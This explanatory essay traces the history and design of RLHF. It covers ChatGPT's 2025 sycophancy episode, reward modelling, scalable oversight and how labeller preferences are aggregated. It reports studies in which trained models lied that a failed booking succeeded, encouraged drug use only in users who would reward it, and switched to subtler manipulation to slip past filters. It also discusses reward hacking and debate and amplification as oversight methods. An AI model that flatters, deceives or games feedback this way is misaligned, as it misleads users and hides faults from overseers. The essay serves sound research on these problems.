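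The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. Slashdot's summary of the report, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but A/B tests showed that users kept coming back and the company overruled it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success.

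The problem also started before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times report, describes puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Restoring the earlier version therefore removed only the latest increase in sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and judge feedback more by users' long-term satisfaction.

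### A pleased user and an instructed labeller

A thumbs-up and a labeller's comparison can both become rewards, but they come from people in very different positions:

| | Labeller making a comparison | User pressing a button |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Someone paid to follow instructions | The person who wanted help, if they feel like answering |
| What they see | Two or more answers to the same prompt | Usually one answer |
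| What the system knows about them | Usually nothing | The conversation, and sometimes earlier ones |

A user who is told that her business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up without seeing a more candid answer. She also rates the answer before she has tried the plan. A labeller doesn't see how the plan turns out either, but the plan isn't hers, and her instructions may tell her to penalise empty praise.

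Users do know what they wanted, which gives them one advantage over labellers. A labeller has to guess, for example, whether someone asking for feedback on a poem wants encouragement or criticism.

The system can influence both labellers and users. It usually has to rely on whatever works on most labellers, because it has no information about which one will judge its answer, but it can adapt to what a user has just said. Five months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what this could lead to in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

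### Training on simulated users

Their main model was a small version of Meta's Llama that had already been through safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the ratings, using a method that learns from individual answers labeled good or bad instead of from pairs, and then repeated the process.

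In one task, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage them.

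Not all real people would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy. A/B tests have a similar weakness, because an average over all users would hide the problem.

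The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the model replaced lying with talking users out of the trip, which was harder to spot. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

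These results are limited because the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the prompts that made these users reward bad answers, and they concede that one of the four tasks was unrealistic. The experiment shows that training will teach a model to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### Training on real hearts

Meta has tested training on user reactions. Users of its chatbot can respond to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a Love reaction. They combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of a Llama model on at least a million prompts each.

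| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The trained models' replies were more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

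The goodbyes show a weakness of rating one message at a time. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned to score farewells highly, and the most heavily trained version of the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. If people had compared a farewell with a useful reply at the same point in a conversation, they would probably have preferred the useful reply.

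Han and colleagues showed that users' reactions can distort a model's behaviour, but they didn't measure whether those reactions make it sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that users do rate agreement highly. In the experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or was told to treat their actions as unjustified. Those whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also became surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Because the experiment compared approval with disapproval, the differences might have been smaller if the other chatbot had been balanced.

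### How far the likeness to engagement feeds holds

Han and colleagues say their method draws on recommender systems. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. If the Times report is right, OpenAI's release decision also resembles the social media cases, because the company chose a version that people kept returning to.

As a training signal, a thumbs-up is closer to a stated opinion than a click or an hour of viewing, which show what someone did. It is more like YouTube's viewer surveys and shares their weakness that people can be very satisfied with something false. Asking users what they like therefore won't fix sycophancy, though it might fix a feed full of things people regret watching.

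A chatbot also writes its answers for one person, while a feed chooses from what others have posted. The chatbot therefore has more room to flatter, but it has no publishers who learn to provoke arguments, as they did on Facebook. OpenAI could undo its update in a day because the fault was in one model, whereas restoring an old ranking formula wouldn't immediately change what thousands of publishers had learned to post.

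### Flattery without thumbs

Paid labellers also reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also helped an answer, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

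Williams and colleagues point out that these crowdworkers had talked to the models themselves, which made them more like users than most labellers are. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues showed other crowdworkers a stranger's misconception with two replies, one that corrected it and one that argued for it persuasively. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. People can therefore reward a reply that agrees with a misconception because it convinces them, even when it doesn't flatter them.

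Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training magnifies such a bias. In the simplest case, suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake with probability *p*, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer *g* points above every correction. With a KL penalty of strength *β*, the best policy agrees with probability:

new *p* = *p*e^(*g*/*β*) / (*p*e^(*g*/*β*) + 1 − *p*)

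If *p* is 20% and *g* and *β* are both 1, the model agrees 40% of the time after training. Halving the penalty *β* raises that to 65%. With the original penalty, a model that starts at 1% reaches only about 3%, so training has much less effect on a model that rarely agreed to begin with. If corrections score higher than agreement, *g* is negative and the same training reduces sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreeing with users or correcting them. They took a set of questions in which the user was wrong and used the models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had a higher average score for 30% to 40% of the questions. Under best-of-*n* sampling, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. The researchers suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers,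 but they didn't test this.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that the bias depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how. They measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable of two answers. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right, which means much of it wasn't sycophancy. But when users made unjustified moral claims, it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and −2.3 in the five-country data. That fits Shapira's suspicion, though the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

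The problem persists when AI judges replace people. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward to the choices of an AI judge following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The reward favoured sycophancy even though the principles discourage it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write grading criteria for qualities such as supportiveness, and some of the criteria penalised answers for challenging the user. They picked 20 qualities likely to have this effect and trained a small model on each. The models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite quality.

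Reward models can also directly favor answers that match a user's opinion. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five public reward models on questions they had judged correctly, adding a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer 12% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

Sycophancy can increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, but the result makes OpenAI's suspicion that memory can worsen sycophancy more plausible.

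## What the safety aim changed in the design

Sycophancy arises partly because people approve of answers they shouldn't. Paul Christiano expected human judgment to be a weak point before he worked on the 2017 experiment. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he says he has believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it to act in ways they rate highly. But he thought simple versions of this might fail, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

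Christiano hoped to fix these weaknesses with more elaborate methods, such as amplification, in which a person works on a hard question by giving parts of it to AI systems, and a new system learns from the result. All these methods required machines to learn from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought even the basic version was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems. Many alignment researchers also thought it was impractical. He worked on RLHF to make research on the more elaborate methods possible and to give people a reason to do it.

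### The plan before the experiment

Much of the later design appears in Christiano's early blog posts. In *Efficient feedback*, he considered a system that answers questions. If it learned only to copy human answers, it couldn't do better than people on questions it found easy. People could score its answers instead, but they would have to keep scoring as its answers changed. Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the scores and using its predictions to train the system at the same time. He thought the idea was straightforward but suspected it would be hard to make work well.

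In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano imagined himself as the rater. Scoring a single action felt very hard, because a fair score depends on what else the system could have done. He thought predicting which of two outputs a person would prefer was much more promising, especially early in training, when all the outputs are bad. Because preferences might be circular, he also proposed treating them as a game between two players and looking for its equilibrium. The 2017 system used ordinary scores instead, but Munos, Valko and colleagues took the game approach with language models in 2023.

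Christiano and Dario Amodei then wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, John Schulman and Dan Mané. One of the problems it covers is scalable oversight, or how to train a system well when people can check only a little of what it does. In its example, a robot cleans an office. The robot's owner could judge the work properly by inspecting the room for hours, but during training she has time only for a glance, so the robot may learn to hide the mess under a rug.

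"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed experiments in which a program sees its reward for only some of its attempts. The first might show the reward for a random 10% of attempts at balancing a pole. Later experiments would use Atari games, then a harder task such as robot locomotion. If the program needed few enough rewards, a person could supply them directly. The paper cited the grasping robot of Daniel and colleagues as an existing version with human feedback, and predicted that a good solution would be useful "independent of its relevance to safety". The 2017 experiment stayed close to this plan but used comparisons instead of rewards.

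### Tasks people can judge but not perform

The first of Christiano and colleagues' four aims for the 2017 system was to learn tasks that people can't necessarily demonstrate but can recognise when done well. Akrour's group had the same aim in 2011 because an engineer can't show every robot in a swarm what to do, and that practical reason is enough to explain the design.

Safety researchers also wanted a method that would keep working on systems more capable than people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion partly through a move that no human would have recommended. A system that learns from demonstrations rarely plays far better than the demonstrator, whereas a person judging the system only has to evaluate the outcome.

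Their argument assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They accept that this fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. Asking for an explanation usually makes evaluation easier again, since checking an explanation is easier than writing one. None of this required a different system in 2017, but it shaped what they planned to build afterwards.

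### Ordinary people as judges

The second aim was to let non-experts teach the system. TAMER's trainers, some of whom couldn't program, had done this in 2009. But several systems that learned from comparisons had used a formula or program as the judge, and Christiano considered doing the same. That would have shown that a program can learn from a practical number of judgments. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling.

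The safety aim probably affected the choice to use non-expert judges, though indirectly. Christiano wanted to win over researchers who thought human evaluation was impractical, and a formula could not have shown them that real people's answers were good enough. It also helped that contractors were cheap. For two of the eight robot tasks, however, a member of the research team supplied the comparisons because time was short.

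It is harder to argue that using non-experts makes a system safer. OpenAI warned that people who don't understand a task well may give less helpful feedback, and judges believed its robot hand was grasping an object when it wasn't. As systems take on harder work, fewer people will be able to spot such errors.

### Feedback throughout training

Leike and colleagues presented continuing feedback as a safety feature in 2017. Christiano had already argued more precisely, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, that people should keep labelling a random sample of a system's decisions while it is in use, because a system that learned from old examples may go wrong in new situations. He argued that they should choose each case only after the system has acted, so that it can't predict which cases they will check and behave well only in those.

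Suppose people check a random 1% of a system's actions. If it misbehaves 500 times, they have more than a 99% chance of checking at least one of those actions. If it misbehaves only once, they have a 1% chance of checking that action, and the harm may be done before they do. Random checks therefore work well against recurring faults but poorly against the sudden, irreversible harm that also worried Christiano.

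The 2017 system did not offer this protection. It didn't pick its questions at random, and people answered them at about half the rate once the policy had trained for twice as many steps. Christiano and colleagues' main argument for continuing feedback was that an improving policy reaches new situations, where the old comparisons are a poor guide. That argument applies equally to someone who only wants a working robot, and earlier systems such as APRIL had also asked for judgments as their policies changed.

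By 2020, researchers at OpenAI had switched to collecting comparisons in large batches because this made label quality easier to control. The switch also suggests that practical needs came first. The researchers still cared about safety, and a later batch could still correct a bad policy, but nobody was watching for mistakes throughout training.

### Hiding the real score

Whatever their motive, researchers who want to know what a program can learn from comparisons have to hide the score from it. The tests of APRIL already did this in 2012.

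*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested a different test, in which a program would receive its true score only occasionally but could always see the number on the screen, and would have to discover that the number was a useful substitute. In one variation, the program could change the displayed number without changing its true score, so researchers could see whether it cheated. The 2017 researchers blacked out the number, which gave a cleaner measure of what comparisons can teach but meant they could not test for this kind of cheating.

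Christiano and colleagues also removed a penalty from some of the robots' scores. The standard tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, but the people judging the robots couldn't see torques in a video. Removing the penalty made the test fairer, but it also left out a central safety problem, that a system may do harm its judge can't see.

### Cheating as a subject of research

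People had noticed programs getting high scores in unwanted ways long before 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an evolutionary algorithm that had to design a circuit to keep time, but produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Amodei, Christiano and their co-authors argued that such cases have common causes, which researchers should study in their own right instead of treating each case as a one-off mistake in the goal. Most existing work was theoretical, so they asked for experiments that would provoke the problem deliberately.

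They also listed possible defences. One was to combine several rewards, since a trick that exploits one may not work on the others. The 2017 system averaged three reward models, but its designers said only that this had helped in early experiments. Another defence was to finish training the reward before the policy starts, so that the policy can't influence it, but then nobody can correct the reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues confirmed this danger in 2018 with their frozen reward models.

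Someone who only wanted a good Atari player would have had little reason to run that experiment, because training with a reward model that was updated during training already worked better. Someone who only wanted better answers would likewise have had little reason to run the later study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which kept optimizing policies far past the point where their answers got worse. The safety aim therefore explains this choice better than the other four.

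Even here, practical and safety reasons overlap. A company that sells a chatbot needs to know how far it can train the model before quality falls. The usual defence against this, the KL penalty, came from work on melodies and chatbots.

### Help for judges

In all these systems, the judge has to be able to tell which result is better. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks where she can't do this alone. It uses AI systems that people have already trained to help them judge the next system. Suppose a council wants an AI system to design new supports for Mill Bridge, but its engineer can't fully check a design herself:

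1. She trains one helper to check load calculations and another to predict rust, using cases she can judge.
2. The helpers report on two designs for the bridge.
3. She reads the reports and picks the better design. A reward model learns from many such choices.
4. The design system trains against that reward model. It can later help her judge plans for a whole road network.

The method relies on the helpers' work being easier to judge than the whole design, and on errors not building up from one level to the next. If a helper has learned to write reassuring reports, the engineer may pick unsafe designs, and the design system will learn to produce more of them. Leike and colleagues described the proposal as a research direction and said its success was not guaranteed.

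Debate helps the judge by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers and rewarding the one that persuades her. One might argue that a bridge design is safe, and the other might reply that the design assumes lorries weigh half as much as they do. The judge then needs to check only that figure. Supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, but a persuasive system might still beat a truthful one. In the study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, crowdworkers sometimes preferred a persuasive defence of a misconception to a correction.

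Debate and amplification use the same machinery as RLHF, which fits Christiano's account of RLHF as a first step. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 intending to start with RLHF and then move on to debate. Christiano planned to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification around the end of that year. Both projects took about two and a half times as long as he had expected. An early attempt in 2017, using an older kind of language model, didn't look promising enough to scale up.

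The idea of splitting up a hard task was the first to produce working systems. Christiano's team at OpenAI began with simple settings in which people needed AI help with parts of a task. One was summarising whole books, which labellers don't have time to read for every comparison. A model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so people could judge each step without reading the book. OpenAI also trained models to write critiques of answers, because checking a specific objection is easier than searching for a flaw. These systems used the central idea of recursive reward modelling, but not its long chain of increasingly capable helpers.

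Debate took longer. Christiano had expected it to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but in 2023 he said he had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, described methods for scalable oversight as promising directions that might not yet be in general use.

By 2026, language models were making many of the comparisons that labellers used to make. This mainly saves labour, and doesn't necessarily let people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate before. Research on the harder problem continues, some of it on a very small scale. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), for example, studies a method that limits how far ahead an agent plans and relies on an overseer's approval of its actions. The experiments use a simulated world where the agent can interfere with a camera,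 and test what happens when a model has to learn what the overseer would approve.

### Would others have built it anyway?

If other researchers were about to develop RLHF, the safety aim may have affected when it appeared more than how it was designed. Christiano argued in the comments on his 2023 post that someone would have built it "sooner or later". His group worked on it before it had much commercial value, and he thought others would have done so once it mattered. He gave the example of Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would have developed RLHF or something equally good.

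Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT came out. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also rejected the example of Schulman, because Schulman had safety motives of his own and might have avoided RLHF if persuaded that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

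Habryka is right that Schulman's case is poor evidence of what would have happened without safety researchers, since Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. DeepMind is not an independent case either, because its safety team worked on the 2017 experiment and Irving later moved there. Habryka also pointed to the time since GPT-3, which he put at a year and a half. It was closer to two and a half years, so other companies had even longer to act. But Christiano replied that OpenAI had improved its models considerably in that time, including with InstructGPT.

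Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether simpler methods would have been good enough. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. That belief rested on another person's guess, and one commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly. OpenAI's test is better evidence. Labellers clearly preferred the full InstructGPT to the version trained only on imitation. Imitation was therefore a weaker substitute than Christiano suggested, but its weakness also gave other companies a good reason to develop RLHF.

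Other groups had come close, with robots by 2014 and with chatbots by 2019. Somebody would probably have combined the parts eventually, but when is much less clear. The fact that nobody independently built an RLHF system before ChatGPT is evidence that it would have happened later, though companies had much less commercial reason to build one then. After ChatGPT they had plenty of reason, but they could also copy OpenAI.

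## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists the ten cases by date and shows which of the five ingredients of RLHF each one had. If a case's comparisons didn't come from asking people directly, the cell gives their source.

| Case | Comparisons | Scores | Unseen items | Choosing pairs | Optimising behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone's scales, 1927 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
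| Chess ratings, 1960 | Game results | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Backgammon, 1988 | Expert's moves | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Web search, 2002–2009 | Clicks and grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| School essays, from 2006 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Recommender systems, from 2008 | Clicks and viewing | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Robots, 2009–2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
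| Language models, 2019–2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs ratings | Yes | Presumably | No | Yes |

The earliest cases already included asking and scoring, and Tesauro's network added scores for unseen items in 1988. Choosing pairs has no clear beginning. Tournament organisers pair chess players with equal scores, but to find a winner rather than to learn as much as possible from each game. Optimising behaviour came last, in 2009, when TAMER's trainers taught programs to play Tetris and a simulated search engine adjusted its own ranking. The robot row combines several systems, many of which used a formula or a program as the judge.

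Work on language models has mostly lacked a systematic method for choosing which pairs to compare. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they "didn't have a systematic plan" for which models' summaries to compare. According to *Reviving The Classics* (2025), later work also relied mostly on rules of thumb.

### Borrowing and resemblance

Two methods can look alike because one team learned from the other, or because a problem has few good solutions. Citations help show which happened. Besides Bradley and Terry, Elo, and Akrour's group, Christiano and colleagues cite Luce and work on interactive evolution, in which people breed pictures or game characters by picking the ones they like. They don't cite Thurstone, anything on learning to rank, or Tesauro, even though Tesauro's network compared two backgammon positions in much the same way as the 2017 reward model compared two clips.

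One field can also influence another indirectly. APRIL, one of the robot systems that Christiano and colleagues built on in 2017, fitted its scores with a version of Joachims's method for search engines. Christiano and colleagues replaced that fitting method, so the influence of web search is clearer in their predecessors' work than in their own.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues explicitly traced their reward modelling to learning to rank and cited two of Joachims's papers on clicks. Christiano and Amodei worked on both that project and the 2017 one, but a statement from 2020 can't show what they had in mind three years earlier.

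The influence of chess ratings is easier to see. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes win rates, Elo ratings and reward-model scores as conceptually "interchangeable". By contrast, Lambert and colleagues observe that RLHF papers seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, although it is closely related to reward modelling.

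### Measuring and optimising

The cases differ in how the scores affect what people judge next. Thurstone's students judged crimes and the examiners judged essays, in both cases to produce a scale, and scoring the crimes and essays didn't change them. Search engines and recommenders use their scores to rank items, so people mostly click on items that the scores have already put near the top. RLHF goes further, because training on the scores changes the policy, which then writes new answers for labellers to compare.

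*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that optimisation can magnify errors that look minor in the scores. Suppose two summaries are equally good, but the reward model scores one of them 0.2 too high. This is a small prediction error, which raises the expected share of labellers who prefer that summary from 50% to 55%. But the best policy under a KL penalty of strength *β* multiplies the odds of writing it rather than the other by e^(0.2/*β*). Stiennon and colleagues set *β* at 0.05, which makes the factor e⁴, or about 55. If the starting model was equally likely to write either summary, the best policy would write the overrated one about 55 times as often. Real training may stop well short of that policy, but it moves towards it.

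Measurement can turn into optimisation when people have a reason to aim for the score, as AI companies did with Chatbot Arena.

### Which checks AI training kept

Thurstone repeated 21 of his 210 pairs to see whether the answers changed. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the most widely used RLHF datasets don't allow this check, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice. They found some repeats in PRISM, a dataset of ratings out of 100. In an extreme case, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100. The same person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges, though comparisons might be more consistent than ratings.

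Stiennon and colleagues kept a version of the check. Most of their batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a model trained to imitate them, and the rate at which labellers preferred one over the other stayed roughly constant. Like Thurstone's repeats, this tracks only the group's totals.

Developers test a reward model on comparisons left out of training. This is stricter in one way than Thurstone's check, which compared predicted and observed proportions in the same data he had used to fit his model. But Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one judgment per pair, so most pairs had no observed proportion to compare with the prediction. Developers can still check predictions across many pairs, as Anthropic did. When the model gives one answer a 75% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that answer in about three-quarters of such pairs.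 The predictions can pass this check on average even if they are badly wrong for particular kinds of pairs.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied a more demanding test to AI models' own choices. It used the rule that Tversky's gamblers broke: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly all the tests, the choices broke this rule by more than chance could explain. That counts against Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V, but not against his Case III, which allows unequal dispersions that can break the rule.

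Comparisons cancel out a judge's severity but not their carelessness. The 2017 system treated 10% of answers as random, whoever gave them. To estimate each labeller's carelessness separately, a developer needs to know who gave each answer. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, points out that standard training omits this information. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that datasets don't reliably identify labellers and usually contain no direct measure of their state when they answered.

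Developers have dealt with careless labellers in other ways. Stiennon and colleagues dismissed the weakest. Anthropic selected many of its labellers by the quality of their conversations with the model, and hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for less checking. It later found that its researchers agreed with the labellers only about 63% of the time.

Examiners use a reliability coefficient, which adaptive pairing can inflate, but RLHF papers usually report how often people agree on which option is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a separate group 77%. But agreement depends heavily on how hard the pairs are to judge. Stiennon's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, 80% on the easiest, and 95% when they had discussed them. The reliability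 coefficient also describes scores built from many judgments, so 73% agreement on single judgments doesn't show how reliable the scores are.

Whether labellers should agree depends on their role, as Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Stiennon and colleagues wanted labellers to apply the researchers' own standards, so they could treat disagreement as error. If labellers represent the public, developers need to know how they disagree.

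### Two tastes in one score

Take again the 60 labellers who like short summaries and the 40 who like detailed ones. Suppose they compare three summaries of the Mill Bridge story: a short one, a detailed one, and a detailed one that is badly written. Everyone prefers the good detailed summary to the badly written one. The 60 put the short summary first, and the 40 put it last. If every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives:

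| Summary | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 70% | 0.62 |
| Short | 60% | 0.31 |
| Detailed, badly written | 20% | −0.93 |

The short summary beats each of the others 60% of the time, but the good detailed one gets the highest score because it always beats the badly written one. Without the badly written summary, the short one would come first.

This is an example of a general result that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, such as a labeller's taste. With unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks items by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. Thurstone's method had required that groups not be split in this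 way.

Labellers can manipulate a Borda count by lying. If the 60 pretended to prefer the badly written summary to the good detailed one, the short summary would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that asks students whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information benefits 20% of users by 10 units each and wastes the other users' time, a loss of 1 unit each. The average user gains 1.2 units, but leaving the information out wins 80% of comparisons, so training removes it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone. Under some mild conditions, standard training does get that order right if opinions vary in the same way for every item. The researchers also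 warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

To detect hidden context, they trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. One version uses Thurstone's Case III formula, and a neural network predicts the average and spread of each answer's scores. They tested it on Anthropic's data, where labellers had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Differences between answers' average scores explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data.

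The merged data also made an ordinary reward model less safe. It preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Another version of the new method, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, reduced this to 13%. This version judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

A simpler remedy is to ask a separate question about each quality. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), labellers agreed 62% of the time when they gave one overall preference. They agreed 69% of the time when judging only helpfulness and 67% when judging only safety.

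### Modelling individual labellers

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise comparisons. In the Mill Bridge example, full rankings would show the two groups at once. InstructGPT's labellers ranked several answers, but the rankings were split into pairs for training.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate each labeller's competence, *c*, together with the scores:

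P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*c*(*a* − *b*)))

If A scores 1.1 more than B, a labeller with a competence of 1 picks A 75% of the time. One with a competence of 0 guesses, and one with a competence of −1 picks A only 25% of the time. A similar model from 2013 needed test questions with known answers to get started, but this model doesn't. It outperformed earlier methods, especially when many labellers answered at random. But it assumes that everyone judges by the same scores, so it can rate labellers with a sincere minority taste as careless or deliberately wrong.

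Raj corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale, such as how harshly they rate, but not for differences in taste. The method stretches and shifts the reward model's scores to fit each person's ratings, and relies more on the average person when an individual's ratings give an imprecise estimate. For 1,394 people in PRISM, the typical error fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. But accuracy at predicting which of two answers a person would prefer stayed at 68%, because stretching and shifting the scores doesn't change their order.

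Researchers have also begun to check AI judges the way examiners check human ones. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and is related to the Bradley–Terry model, to separate a summary's quality from the severity of whoever rated it, and also reports reliability. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses human ratings of hate speech to set a severity scale, and finds that every AI model it tested flagged content more readily than the median human did.

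### Is measurement the goal?

A developer could argue that a reward model only has to predict preferences well enough to improve the policy. Lambert and colleagues chose the term "reward model" partly because it describes a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of human values.

Stiennon's results give this reply some support. Taking the majority of three labellers' answers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one answer per pair to cover more pairs. Leaving out workers with poor agreement didn't make the reward model more accurate, and even answers labellers were unsure about were worth including. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent labellers would improve a reward model.

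More data helps less if the errors lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did. Part of that gap may be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Measuring how accurately a model predicts comparisons can also miss the problem of merged tastes. In the Mill Bridge example, the fitted scores correctly predict the winner in 67% of comparisons, which would look normal beside the 68% that Siththaranjan's ordinary reward model achieved. But the summary with the highest score loses to the short one 60% of the time.

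Predicting labellers' answers may be enough when they are applying a developer's own standards to a task like summarising. But accurate predictions of pooled answers don't establish a company's claim that its model reflects what people in general want.
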